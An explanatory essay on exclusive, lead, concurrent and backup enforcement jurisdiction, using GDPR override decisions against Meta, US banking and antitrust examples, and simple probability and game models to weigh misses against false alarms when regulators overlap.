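# Concurrent and Exclusive Enforcement Jurisdiction as a Safeguard Against Regulator Failure

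## Exclusive, lead and concurrent enforcement, and the ways a regulator fails

Enforcement jurisdiction is an authority's legal power to investigate breaches of a rule, bring cases, and impose penalties or ask a court to impose them. It is exclusive when only one authority may enforce a given rule against a given company. It is concurrent when two or more authorities may each enforce against the same conduct without the other's permission. Several mixed designs are also common. A US appeals court remarked in 2001 that "we live in an age of overlapping and concurring regulatory jurisdiction", a line quoted in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street* (Gersen, 2013).

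The case for a second authority is that the first may fail. Camacho and Glicksman (2013), in *Functional Government in 3-D*, collect the arguments on both sides. When more bodies have the power to act, it is more likely that one of them will, which matters most where inaction could cause severe or irreversible harm. But a second authority also costs money, may contradict the first, and lets each blame the other. Economists also worry that the first regulator may work less hard when another shares its authority.

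### Who writes the rule and who enforces it

Legislatures often give the power to make rules and the power to enforce them to different bodies. Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national air quality standards, and the states have the main responsibility for plans to meet them. In workplace safety, the labor secretary writes the standards and an independent commission judges alleged violations.

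One rulebook can therefore have many enforcers. For example, Article 56 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, by default gives exclusive power to the country where a platform has its main establishment. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, has exclusive power over the special duties of the very largest platforms. The Commission may also enforce those platforms' ordinary duties, and the home country can still act where the Commission has not opened proceedings over the same infringement. Slides from Latvia's consumer regulator, PTAC, give a working rule that systemic infringements by the largest platforms go to the Commission and individual ones go to the national coordinator.

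American privacy law works in roughly the opposite way, with many rulebooks and one main enforcer for each. As Hyman and Kovacic (2020) describe in *State Enforcement in a Polycentric World*, the health department leads on medical records, the education department enforces the law on student records, and the communications regulator covers telecoms providers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the general consumer protection agency, handles much of the rest, though its statute largely exempts banks, common carriers and non-profits. These regulators provide little backup for one another. If the education department neglects student records, the health department cannot enforce the student-records law in its place.

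The number of regulators matters less than how many of them can enforce the same rule against the same conduct, and whether the rule reaches that conduct at all. Gersen calls the first exclusivity and the second completeness. Two agencies can share authority over most of a field and still leave part of it that neither covers. Overlapping rules are a separate issue. Turk (2018), in *The Underappreciated Dilemmas of Overlapping Financial Regulations*, distinguishes rules that work better together from rules that make each other less effective, and suggests applying the same distinction to agencies.

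Whether agencies should share authority may also depend on the task. Camacho and Glicksman doubt that two agencies need to do the same research on a pollutant's health risks. They are much more reluctant to give up a second enforcer for the sake of efficiency, because that would remove the backup if the first fails to act. On this view, a legislature could fund one agency to do the research and two to enforce the law.

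### Six arrangements

Exclusive jurisdiction is the simplest of the three arrangements. Under the Digital Services Act, for example, a small platform answers only to the regulator of the country where it has its main establishment.

Under lead enforcement, one authority runs a case on behalf of all the authorities concerned, and the others may object or overrule it. The best-known example is the one-stop-shop in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives cross-border cases to the data protection authority where the company has its main EU establishment. American finance has a blunter version, in which the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators, can order a supervisory agency by majority vote to take enforcement action against certain firms that run the financial system's infrastructure. Gersen warns that such schemes make it harder to tell which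 institution is responsible for what.

Supervisors can also take turns. US law requires annual on-site examinations of insured banks (OpenJurist, *12 USC 1820*), and for many state-chartered banks a federal and a state supervisor alternate in conducting them.

US antitrust enforcement has had both kinds of concurrent jurisdiction, with and without an agreed division of cases. The FTC and the Justice Department both enforce competition law. In the 1920s, according to Hyman and Kovacic, the two agencies sometimes opened files on the same conduct, which is concurrent jurisdiction without coordination. They then worked out a "clearance" process, formal since 1948, that assigns each matter to one agency, traditionally the one with more experience of the industry. Clearance does not change either agency's legal powers. In 2019 the two agreed that the FTC would look at Facebook and Amazon, and the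 Justice Department at Google and Apple. About two months later the Justice Department announced a review of social media and some online retail, which lawyers read as a move into the areas assigned to the FTC.

Last comes backup authority, the power to act only if the first authority fails to. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, has it over banks that another federal agency supervises. The statute, which the Federal Reserve publishes, sets out the steps:

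1. The FDIC recommends an enforcement action to the bank's main regulator in writing, with its reasons.
2. The regulator has 60 days to take that action or offer a plan that the FDIC accepts.
3. If it does neither, the FDIC's board may vote to act itself, provided it finds one of several listed dangers, such as unsafe practices or a risk to the insurance fund.
4. In an emergency the board can skip the wait.

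The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, follows a looser rule. It must give way to another federal agency only where that agency has actually exercised its authority over the working conditions in question, according to Mondaq's *OSH Law Primer Part XVII Preemption*, which cites a 2002 Supreme Court ruling.

### One hidden defect, six outcomes

Suppose a company called Larkspur sells a chatbot. Its own tests show that the safety filter stops working in very long conversations, including those with users in crisis. The law requires companies to report such defects, but Larkspur reports nothing and assures its regulators that testing went well. Authority A is the regulator where Larkspur has its head office, and Authority B is the regulator responsible for many of the chatbot's users.

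| Arrangement | Who may open a case | Who can block it | Who can rescue it if A fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | A | A, by doing nothing | No other regulator |
| Lead authority that others can overrule | A, on behalf of all | A, by delay; the others, by objecting to the outcome | B and its colleagues, if they can overrule A or order it to act |
| Supervisors taking turns | Whoever has the current examination, here A | A, until its turn ends | B, at the next examination |
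| Concurrent, with agreed division of cases | A and B in law; A by agreement | A, for as long as B honours the agreement | B, by renegotiating or breaking the agreement |
| Concurrent, without coordination | A, B, or both at once | Neither can stop the other | B, at any time |
| Backup authority | A | A, during the waiting period | B, after the waiting period or in an emergency |

In the lead-authority row, B's right to object to A's decision is worth little if A never makes one, so B also needs a way to force A to start. The American council has that power over the firms in its remit.

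The larger problem is that every rescue in the last column assumes B knows about the defect. Larkspur has hidden it from B as well, so B would see no reason to use its legal right to step in.

### Misses and false alarms

A regulator fails when it has a duty to act on a violation but overlooks it, ignores it, acts too late or decides wrongly. A miss is a violation that goes without effective enforcement. If A fails to deal with Larkspur, the violation is a miss under exclusive jurisdiction, but under concurrent jurisdiction it is a miss only if B fails too.

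A false alarm, the opposite error, is enforcement against conduct that was lawful or harmless. If either authority can act alone, a mistake by one is enough to produce a false alarm, so the design that reduces misses tends to add false alarms. Requiring several authorities to agree tends to reduce false alarms but add misses.

The two errors can be hard to tell apart while a case is running. In 2017 the FTC brought a complaint over the chipmaker Qualcomm's patent licensing, and in 2019 a district court found illegal monopolization. Hyman and Kovacic recount that the Justice Department, the other federal antitrust agency, then urged the appeals court to throw the ruling out. Either the FTC had raised a false alarm or the Justice Department was arguing for a miss, depending on which agency was right. The appeals court reversed the judgment in 2020, more than three years after the complaint,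 but the reversal settles the matter only as far as the law of that case goes.

### Would the second regulator fail too?

*Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) compares overlapping agencies to the engines on a jumbo jet, which has more than one because it can usually land with one. Gersen adds that duplication helps most when the errors of the two parts are unrelated, and that agencies, unlike engines, consist of people who change their behaviour when they know there is a backup. How much a second regulator adds therefore depends on why the first one failed.

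Larkspur's case is a failure of information, and B would very probably share it because both authorities read the same false assurances. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several regulators fail together. B would avoid it only if it had its own source of information, such as a whistleblower or the right to inspect.

That right does not always come with the power to enforce. In *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), the US Supreme Court let states sue national banks under state laws that federal law does not displace. It did not let them use administrative subpoenas or examinations, which the Congressional Research Service (2011) describes as reserved to the federal bank regulator. According to FindLaw's summary, the court distinguished the state's role as supervisor from its role as law enforcer. A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can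 take a national bank to court but cannot inspect its files beforehand. This is a serious handicap against a company that hides things. The FDIC is much better placed because its backup authority gives it the same powers over the bank as the main regulator.

Two authorities are less likely to run short of staff at the same time if their funding comes from different sources. Gersen contrasts the National Labor Relations Board with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as they stood in 2013. The Board depended on annual appropriations from Congress and got caught up in political fights over them, while the Bureau drew its budget from the Federal Reserve, outside that process. A single spending bill could therefore have cut the Board's funding without affecting the Bureau's. Two offices funded from the same budget line lack this protection, as do two regulators that compete for the same few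 specialists.

When a regulator lacks the will to enforce, a second regulator can either cure the problem or cause it. It can help because an industry that has captured one regulator must also capture the second. Even without capture, the first regulator's leadership may shelve a case that its investigators want to bring. The Federal Reserve's text of the banking statute guards against this by requiring a regional office of the main regulator to send the FDIC a copy of any request it makes to headquarters for a formal investigation, so headquarters cannot shelve the request without the FDIC knowing about it.

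The harm comes from free-riding, where a regulator does less because it expects another to do the work. Suppose A would rather prosecute Larkspur at its own expense than see it go free, but would most like B to pay. A would bring the case if it were the only regulator able to, but if B can also prosecute, each may wait for the other and neither may act. Gersen makes this point about the US securities and derivatives regulators, each of which may enforce some of the other's rules, and concludes that adding enforcers does not necessarily increase enforcement.

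Formal models by the political scientist Michael Ting, summarised in Gersen's 2011 chapter, suggest that which effect is stronger depends on what the agencies want. A second agency pulls policy back towards the legislature's aims when the agencies' own aims are far from them, but when the agencies already share those aims, free-riding makes the outcome worse than a single agency would have produced. The models describe idealised agencies, but it seems sound to infer that duplication protects better against a reluctant regulator than against a keen one. It also protects poorly if the same president appoints the heads of both agencies.

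Delay depends more on how jurisdiction is divided than on the regulators themselves. If A and B can each act at any time, enforcement starts as soon as the faster one acts, but if B has to wait for A, B's delay is added to A's. Sixty days may be tolerable for a bank whose practices are deteriorating gradually, but it is a long time if people are relying on Larkspur's broken filter every night. An emergency exception helps only if someone recognises the emergency.

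An authority can also lack legal power, or claim to lack it. The EPA argued before the Supreme Court that it had no authority over greenhouse gases, and for many years the Food and Drug Administration held that it had none over tobacco. Gersen uses such cases to challenge the common view of agencies as empire builders. A second enforcer may face the same limit if it enforces the same statute, but may avoid it under a different one.

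Sometimes a regulator fails for purely administrative reasons. In July 2024, according to the European Commission, eight EU countries had named a coordinator for the Digital Services Act but had not yet given it the necessary powers. The Commission could still pursue the largest platforms based in those countries, but the coordinators had exclusive jurisdiction over small platforms, so nobody else could penalize them.

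The remaining kind of failure is wrong judgment. Two agencies with different missions tend to make different mistakes. According to Hyman and Kovacic, when the federal government drafted its medical privacy rules, the health department put patients' privacy first and the Justice Department put the needs of law enforcement first. Either might err, but they probably wouldn't err in the same direction. Two agencies that rely on the same consultants and test results are more likely to make the same mistake.

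The most hopeful evidence comes from *Regulatory Overlap, Overlapping Legal Fields, and Statutory Discontinuities* (Aagaard, 2011), a study of six cases in which the EPA and OSHA shared jurisdiction. In all six, the agencies managed the overlap so that it improved regulation, partly by covering places where one statute stopped and another began. Because overlap went well in every case, the study shows that it can work but not how often it does.

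Bloomberg Government's *Debate Swirls Over Agency Oversight of Workplace Chemical Safety* reports a more recent dispute over whether one of the same two agencies should have to follow the other. OSHA says on its website that many of its exposure limits for workplace chemicals are outdated and inadequate. The EPA can set stricter limits, but a draft bill would forbid it from issuing a chemical rule inconsistent with another agency's requirement for the same substance. One critic reads this as forcing the EPA to weaken its limits to match OSHA's old ones. Randy Rabinowitz of the OSH Law Project sees no inconsistency, because a company that meets the stricter limit also meets the looser one. If the critic is right, a clause meant to prevent contradictory rules would also prevent the EPA from making up for OSHA's inadequate limits.

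## How much a second regulator helps, in numbers

The political scientist Martin Landau borrowed his argument for duplicate agencies from engineering. His 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, opens with a pilot who had landed an airliner with a faulty rudder. The pilot told Landau that the danger was smaller than it looked, because other features of the aircraft could make up for the rudder.

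Landau thought government should also have redundancy, and he rejected the view that overlap between agencies is simply waste. He argued that an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors, in a passage reprinted in *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) on the military procurement blog Acquisition Talk. Landau and Chisholm, in *The Arrogance of Optimism*, later called efficiency "the most pernicious doctrine ever laid on the public administration".

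The mathematics came from John von Neumann, who was trying to build a working computer out of thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. His solution was to feed the same data to several identical machines and accept the answer that most of them gave, so that the whole could be more reliable than any of its parts. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces this solution to a 1956 paper. Landau's version was that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" yield "geometric increases in reliability" (quoted in Acquisition Talk, *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable*, 2022). Each extra part costs about as much as the last, but it divides the risk of total failure again.

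The political scientist Jonathan Bendor uses car brakes as an example in his book *Parallel Systems*, in a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. If one braking circuit fails one time in ten, two circuits fail together one time in a hundred and three fail together one time in a thousand, provided the failures are independent. Ting (2002), in *A Theory of Jurisdictional Assignments in Bureaucracies*, describes Landau's idea as insurance against random failures, but regulators often fail for reasons that are not random.

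### Two regulators and one violation

Suppose Authority A misses a violation with probability *p*, and Authority B has the same miss rate. If their misses are independent, both miss with probability *p*². If they tend to miss the same violations, the figure is higher. The correlation *r* measures this tendency. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when B misses exactly what A misses. The general formula is:

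**both miss = p² + r·p(1 − p)**

A alone would have missed *p*, so B's contribution is the difference:

**extra violations caught = p(1 − p)(1 − r)**

Take a miss rate of 40%. The figure is only an illustration, since nobody can count missed violations without first finding them.

| Correlation *r* | Both miss | Extra catches from B | Chance that B catches what A missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 24% | 60% |
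| 0.5 | 28% | 12% | 30% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the value of the second regulator. The last column is probably the most useful in practice, because it shows how well B is likely to do once A has failed, which is when people want a backup.

A correlation of 0.5 could arise if companies hide a quarter of all violations so well that no regulator can see them, and each regulator independently misses a fifth of the rest. Each regulator then misses 40% of violations overall, both miss the same 28%, and *r* is exactly 0.5. Adding a third regulator of the same kind reduces the share that all of them miss only from 28% to 25.6%, and no number of further regulators will bring it below 25%. With full independence, the third regulator would have cut it from 16% to 6.4%. Landau's geometric gains apply only to violations that some regulator is able to see, and Larkspur's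 broken filter would be in the hidden quarter.

Engineers have run into this problem too. In 1982 all four engines of a British Airways 747 failed in volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean, and they restarted only after the plane had sunk below the cloud. According to Downer, the industry had thought a quadruple engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat the signs of one as an instrument fault. The European rocket Ariane 5 had a spare guidance computer on its first flight in 1996, but the spare ran the same software as the main computer, and both shut down within milliseconds of each other when they met a number too large to handle. Two regulators that rely on a company's own test report have much the same problem.

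Regulators can also miss the same violations because they choose the same targets. Dishman observes in *Enforcement Piggybacking and Multistate Actions* that American enforcers are often drawn to large, wealthy public corporations, so several of them may bring essentially the same case. That leaves fewer people to investigate a small company with a dangerous product. A count of overlapping cases would make enforcement look better staffed than it is, because much of the overlap involves companies that one enforcer would have pursued anyway.

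The correlation can also be negative, if B tends to catch what A misses. With a miss rate of 40% each and *r* at about −0.67, the pair would miss nothing. No real pair of agencies will complement each other this perfectly, but this is a reason to prefer a second regulator with different staff and sources over a copy of the first.

### The price in false alarms

When either regulator can act alone, adding a second one also increases the risk of wrongful enforcement. Suppose each regulator enforces against 5% of the lawful companies it reviews. If their errors are independent, 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of those companies will face action from at least one regulator. The total is slightly lower for similar regulators because their errors more often fall on the same companies. At a correlation of 0.5 between their false alarms, it is 7.4%.

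Requiring both regulators to agree before anyone acts has the reverse effect. Both catch the same violation only 36% of the time, so the miss rate is 64%, while the false alarm rate drops to 0.25%. Von Neumann's majority rule is an intermediate option. With three regulators, any two of which can act together, the miss rate is 35.2% and the false alarm rate is about 0.7%. Both rates are lower than a single regulator's, but the rule requires three full regulators.

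The percentages are incomplete on their own because most companies obey the law most of the time. The last two columns of this table assume that 100 of 2,000 companies are breaking a rule and that all errors are independent.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Violators caught (of 100) | Lawful companies pursued (of 1,900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 40% | 5% | 60 | 95 |
| Two, either can act | 16% | 9.75% | 84 | 185 |
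| Two, both must agree | 64% | 0.25% | 36 | 5 |
| Three, any two can act | 35.2% | 0.7% | 65 | 14 |

Adding a second regulator that can act alone catches 24 more violators but also subjects 90 more innocent companies to enforcement. On these numbers, and ignoring the regulator's salaries, this is worthwhile only if a missed violation does nearly four times as much harm as a false alarm. That is probably not true of a late form, but it is easily true of a defect that could kill people. Courts slightly strengthen the case for a second regulator, because a judge can dismiss a bad case but can't correct a failure to bring one.

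Landau's argument covered only one of two kinds of error. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extended it to both and applied the result to NASA, which can launch an unsafe shuttle or ground a safe one. *Acceptable Risks* (Heimann, 1997) then compared NASA with the Food and Drug Administration's handling of new AIDS drugs. A drug regulator that fears only accidents will keep useful medicines from dying patients. *An Economic Analysis of Regulatory Overlap and Regulatory Competition* (Li, 2015) summarizes Heimann's book as showing that redundancy can prevent one type of error but makes the other more likely.

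Which rule is the cautious one depends on whether the regulators are handing out permission or punishment. Parisi, Schulz and Klick, in *Two Dimensions of Regulatory Competition*, illustrate this with a barber who answers to both the Ministry of Beards and Mustaches and the Bureau of Mustaches and Beards. If a licence from either will do, the barber needs to satisfy only the laxer office. If the barber needs both licences, the stricter office decides. With prosecution it is the other way round: the stricter office decides when either can prosecute, and the laxer one when both must agree. (Confusingly, their word for the joint-approval arrangement is "concurrent".)

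### When extra agencies become extra vetoes

China's review of foreign investment shows what can happen when nobody controls the number of regulators. Li found that Chinese agencies made themselves "additive" rather than "alternative" to each other, so an investor who had satisfied one agency still had to satisfy the next. Li explains this as a rational choice by agencies that wanted to expand and faced few outside limits, and concludes that the drawbacks, including serious delay, outweighed the benefits.

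Suppose five agencies can each veto a deal, and each independently misses 40% of harmful deals. Only 1% of harmful deals would get past all five. But if each agency also wrongly rejects 5% of harmless deals, together they would block almost 23% of those. The 1% figure is also too optimistic, because it assumes that each agency reviews a deal as carefully as it would if it were the only reviewer. Li lists shirked responsibility and greater capture by industry among the risks of the Chinese system.

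Joint approval also tends to make each approval more burdensome. Parisi and colleagues build on Buchanan and Yoon's example of a car park with two owners, where drivers need a permit from each. Neither owner considers the customers the other loses when one raises the price. In the simplest version of the model, a single owner would charge half the highest price any driver would pay and fill half the car park. Two separate owners would together charge two-thirds of that highest price and fill only a third. Agencies that demand paperwork instead of money have a similar incentive to ignore one another's demands. Consistent with this, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, found that contractors in Chinese public-private partnerships had higher compliance costs where there was more bureaucratic redundancy.

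Li accepts that none of this applies directly to enforcement. A company that needs approval from five agencies cannot start until all of them sign, but one that five agencies could prosecute can keep operating until one of them sues. The Chinese case is better evidence against joint approval, and against letting agencies enter a field uninvited, than against giving two authorities the power to prosecute. Li's remedies also address those first two problems. They are a central coordinator and a check, before a new agency gets a role, on whether it would duplicate an existing one.

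### When each regulator waits for the other

The calculations so far assume that A works just as hard after B arrives. Free-riding makes A work less, and a small game shows how much less.

Suppose a successful case against Larkspur is worth 100 to regulator A, whoever brings it, and costs 50 to bring. If A is the only regulator, it sues every time and comes out 50 ahead. Now add regulator B, with the same benefit and cost. If B sues half the time, A gets 50 for certain by suing or 100 half the time by waiting, so it averages 50 either way. The same is true for B, so each settles into suing half the time. The share of cases in which nobody sues therefore rises from zero with one regulator to 25% with two and 35% with three.

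The game also has better outcomes. For example, if A always sues and B always waits, every violation leads to a suit. An agreement to divide up cases, like the American antitrust agencies' clearance process, helps the regulators reach such an outcome, but it removes much of the backup that a second regulator provides.

Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, analyses a richer game in which a legislature decides how many agencies to assign to a task and the agencies choose their own policies or levels of effort. Besides the contrast between reluctant and keen agencies, Ting finds that redundancy is less useful if even one agency roughly shares the legislature's goals, and that several agencies may then do worse than one.

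A reluctant regulator has less effort to cut back when a second one is added. If A is too friendly with Larkspur ever to sue, adding B cannot make it sue less. Ting also finds that a legislature may not need a second agency if it can take the job away from the first. Doing that is slow if it requires a new law.

Free-riding can cancel the benefit of a second regulator if it raises both regulators' miss rates enough. Suppose a single regulator misses 40% of violations. Two independent regulators that each miss a share *q* jointly miss *q*², which exceeds 40% when *q* exceeds about 63%. Each regulator's catch rate would therefore have to fall steeply, from 60% to about 37%, before the pair did worse than one regulator working properly. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, the break-even miss rate is only about 52%, which each regulator reaches by losing about a fifth of its catch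 rate. Correlation and free-riding are therefore much more dangerous together than either is alone.

Adding a second regulator can increase the number of missed violations only if both regulators slacken. When either can act, the pair never misses more than the better one would miss alone. If A keeps catching 60% of violations, B can be idle and the public loses only B's budget. So the first thing to check when a new enforcer arrives is whether the old one is still bringing cases.

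A short formal paper, *Redundancy and Reliability*, reaches a similar conclusion about teams of monitors. Each added monitor leads the others to put in less effort, and the team becomes more reliable only if they don't cut back too far. If a slight cutback already saves each monitor a lot of trouble, they cut back no further and the extra monitor improves reliability. Otherwise, a larger team can be less reliable than a smaller one, even when cost is not a constraint.

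### Sagan's three warnings

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) argued that adding guards could reduce security, for three reasons that apply to most organisations.

One problem with redundancy is that the extra part can itself bring down the whole system. Sagan gives the example of an aircraft on which 40% of engine failures are violent enough to destroy the other engines. Suppose, much too pessimistically, that each engine fails on one flight in ten and that the plane can fly on any one engine. With one engine it crashes on 10% of flights, and with two on 8.2%. With three it crashes on 11.5%, because the third engine adds more risk of a violent failure than it removes by serving as a backup. Sagan reports that Boeing gave the 777 two engines after an analysis of this type.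 At a nuclear site, the equivalent is a guard who works for the terrorists. A regulator could do comparable damage by leaking news of an investigation in time for the company to delete its records, or by losing a badly prepared case and setting a precedent that makes later cases harder for every other enforcer.

Another is free-riding, which Sagan calls "social shirking" and which the technical literature on safety rarely examines.

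Sagan's remaining warning is about overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel protected. The booster joints on the space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals, called O-rings. On the night before the launch in January 1986, four senior managers at the company that made the boosters dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold had stiffened both. This is Sagan's interpretation, and the official inquiry put more emphasis on pressure to launch. Similarly, a legislature could allow a riskier product because two regulators are watching it, or each regulator could accept weaker evidence of safety because it assumes the other will check.

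Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three warnings in a computer simulation of a guard force. In the model, the government hires more guards whenever the public feels less secure than it wants to, but its capacity to supervise them stays fixed. Security rises at first, then falls before reaching the target because the larger force contains more infiltrators. The government responds by hiring even more guards. Shirking makes the decline worse. Overcompensation doesn't cause the decline by itself, but it makes the system more vulnerable to infiltration. The simulation shows that Sagan's account is internally consistent, but not how often it happens in practice.

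Other specialists were only partly convinced by Sagan. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards are not independent parts. In other replies summarised by Ghaffarzadegan, Yellman thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls, and Apostolakis doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, since one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job. Apostolakis's doubt seems the most important for regulators, because an authority that can sue but not inspect, or inspect but not sue, is only a partial backup.

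### What to look for in real cases

Four conditions decide whether a second regulator is worth having, and records of real enforcement can shed light on each of them.

The two authorities should fail independently, meaning that they tend to miss different violations. A long list of companies that both have punished is weak evidence of this. Cases that one authority won after the other had closed, ignored or missed them are much better evidence. Even these cases don't show how often both authorities fail, because violations that both missed don't appear in anyone's records. Downer notes that engineers find it daunting to measure how often two parts fail together. This should be harder still for regulators, which can't be put on a test bench.

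The second regulator needs its own access to information so that it can learn what the first did not. Bank supervision offers unusually direct data on this, because regulators take turns examining the same bank. AI companies may be the hardest case, because they control most of the evidence about their own models.

**Sustained effort.** A drop in A's caseload or staffing after B gains jurisdiction would suggest that A is relying on B, once other changes at the time are accounted for. B also needs practice. A backup authority that has not used its powers for twenty years may no longer have anyone who knows how to use them, and nobody may notice. Downer reports a similar problem in the Boeing 737. In 1995 the US aviation regulator criticised a control for its rudder because the reserve part did so little in normal flight that it could fail without anyone noticing.

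**B must be able to act alone**, opening and finishing a case without A's consent. This condition can fail even when the statute gives both authorities full powers, because B may depend on A to refer the case, hand over the file or agree that B should take it. A case then goes ahead only if both authorities agree. On the numbers above, with independent regulators, 64% of violations would escape instead of 16%, which is worse than having A alone.

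## The GDPR's lead-authority system and its results

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, an Instagram user represented by the privacy campaign group noyb complained to the Belgian data protection authority that the app had forced users to agree to its use of their data. Within a week Belgium sent the complaint to Dublin, because Instagram's owner, Meta, has its main EU establishment there. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) became the lead authority and issued its decision four years and seven months later. The DPC fined Meta €180 million, nearly eight times the maximum it had first proposed, because the other European authorities had overruled it.

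The GDPR allows a more direct test of lead enforcement than most other systems do. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles disputes between the national authorities and publishes its rulings with a summary of the lead authority's draft decision. Outsiders can therefore compare what the lead authority would have done alone with what the others made it do.

### From complaint to vote

People in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) can complain to their own national authority. Under Article 56 of the GDPR, the authority in the country of the company's main establishment leads any cross-border case. A local authority may ask to keep a case that affects only its country, and the lead authority has three weeks to decide whether to take it instead. If authorities disagree about who should lead, the EDPB decides. A company with no establishment in the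 EU has no lead authority.

Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so its Data Protection Commission (DPC) receives many complaints from other countries. From 2018 to the end of 2025, the DPC was the lead authority on 1,927 valid complaints, 67% of which arrived through another country's authority, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

The GDPR sets no deadline for the lead authority's investigation. The lead must share relevant information with the other authorities and send them a draft decision "without delay". The EDPB's *Binding Decision 4/2022 on the dispute submitted by the Irish SA* (2023) gives the dates for the Instagram case. The DPC opened its inquiry in August 2018 and moved to the decision-making stage in April 2021. It showed Meta and noyb a preliminary draft in December 2021 and sent the other authorities a draft decision on 1 April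 2022.

Under Article 60, the other authorities have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", which must explain what is wrong with the draft and why that endangers people's rights. The draft binds all the authorities if none of them objects. Otherwise, the lead authority can revise the draft and recirculate it, or reject the objection and refer the dispute to the EDPB. Ten authorities objected to the Instagram draft. The DPC tried to persuade them in July, but seven maintained their objections, and it referred the dispute in August.

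Article 65 makes the EDPB's vote binding. The board has one month to reach a two-thirds majority and can take a second month in complex cases. If it still has no decision, a simple majority is enough in the following two weeks, so a minority cannot block a ruling for long. The EDPB tells the lead authority what to change, and the lead authority issues the final decision, including any fine, in its own name.

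The Instagram complaint had been open for 46 months before the other authorities received a draft decision they could object to. The rest of the process, including the objections, the vote and the final decision, took nine months. In the Facebook version of the case, the draft was out by October 2021, but the authorities then argued about it for more than a year.

### What the override changed

The authorities agreed on most of the facts about Facebook and Instagram. The Irish DPC's *Decision of the Data Protection Commission* (2023) on Facebook described the essential facts as "simple and not in dispute". Before the GDPR took effect, Meta had switched from relying on users' consent for most of its data use to relying on its contract with them. It argued that personalised advertising was part of the service it had promised. The DPC thought the GDPR allowed this in principle. Other authorities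 thought that a social network could perform its contract without behavioural advertising (advertising based on what users do), and the EDPB agreed. The EDPB could reach that conclusion from the existing file, which makes this kind of legal error fairly easy to correct by override.

The table compares the draft with the outcome in four cases against Meta and its subsidiary WhatsApp.

| Case | Draft fine | Final fine | Other changes |
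|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, transparency (2021) | €30–50 million | €225 million | Further breaches found |
| Facebook, advertising (2022) | €28–36 million | €210 million | Contract ruled out as a legal basis; a breach of fairness added |
| Instagram, advertising (2022) | €18–23 million | €180 million | Same as Facebook |
| Facebook, data transfers to the US (2023) | None | €1.2 billion | Order to stop storing data already sent |

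The draft fine for Facebook comes from the National Law Review's *Irish DPC Draft Decision Permits Facebook to Rely on Contractual Necessity* (2021), and the draft fines for WhatsApp and Instagram come from the EDPB's rulings. The DPC proposed at most €109 million in total, and the final fines totaled €1,815 million, almost 17 times as much. The difference is about 42% of the €4.04 billion in fines that the DPC issued between 2018 and the end of 2025. Ireland's reputation as Europe's heaviest finer of technology companies is therefore due in large part to the authorities that overruled the DPC.

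The fine in the WhatsApp case rose partly because of a dispute over how to count multiple infringements. According to the EDPB's *Binding decision 1/2021 on the dispute arisen on the draft decision* (2021), the DPC had found three infringements but proposed a fine only for the gravest. The French, German and Portuguese authorities objected. The EDPB agreed that, on the Irish reading, breaking several rules would lead to the same fine as breaking one. It told the DPC to count all three infringements, up to the legal maximum for the gravest. A German authority also complained that the proposed sum was "hardly noticeable for the undertaking". The following year, the Dutch authority made a similar point about Instagram, calculating that Meta would earn the fine back in a few hours.

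In the transfers case, the authorities disagreed only about punishment. The DPC's *Inquiry concerning data transfers from the EU/EEA to the US* records that all 47 other authorities (Germany has one for each state) accepted that Meta had broken the law and should suspend its transfers. Four also wanted a fine. The DPC thought a fine would go beyond what was "appropriate, proportionate and necessary", but the EDPB overruled it. So an objection from a few authorities can lead to a very large change, provided that most of the board votes for it.

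In all four cases the override made the outcome stricter. The rules also allow an authority to object that a draft finds an infringement where there is none, but on this record the override mainly corrects leniency. It offers less protection against mistaken findings of infringement, which the courts mostly have to correct.

### How often Ireland was overruled

In May 2023 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported that the EDPB had overruled 75% of Ireland's decisions in major EU cases. The group saw Ireland as the bottleneck in European enforcement, slow to produce draft decisions and too lenient in them.

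The percentage is weaker evidence about Irish decisions in general than it seems, because a case reaches a vote only if another authority objects and the DPC refuses to give way. The DPC is also the lead authority for the companies whose practices divide European regulators most. An authority that oversaw only local retailers could be just as lenient without anyone in another country noticing. Of the 1,519 cross-border complaints the DPC had concluded as lead authority by the end of 2025, well under 1% went to a vote. That figure is misleading in the opposite direction, because most of the complaints ended without a formal decision.

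The count also leaves out objections that are settled without a vote. In 2025 one authority objected to an Irish draft decision about Microsoft's handling of a user's request for their data. The DPC worked out a revised draft with that authority, and all the others accepted it. The objection may have changed the decision considerably, yet it would not count as an overruling. The other authorities agreed with some large Irish decisions from the start, including the €265 million fine that the DPC imposed on Meta in November 2022 after outsiders had scraped data from Facebook.

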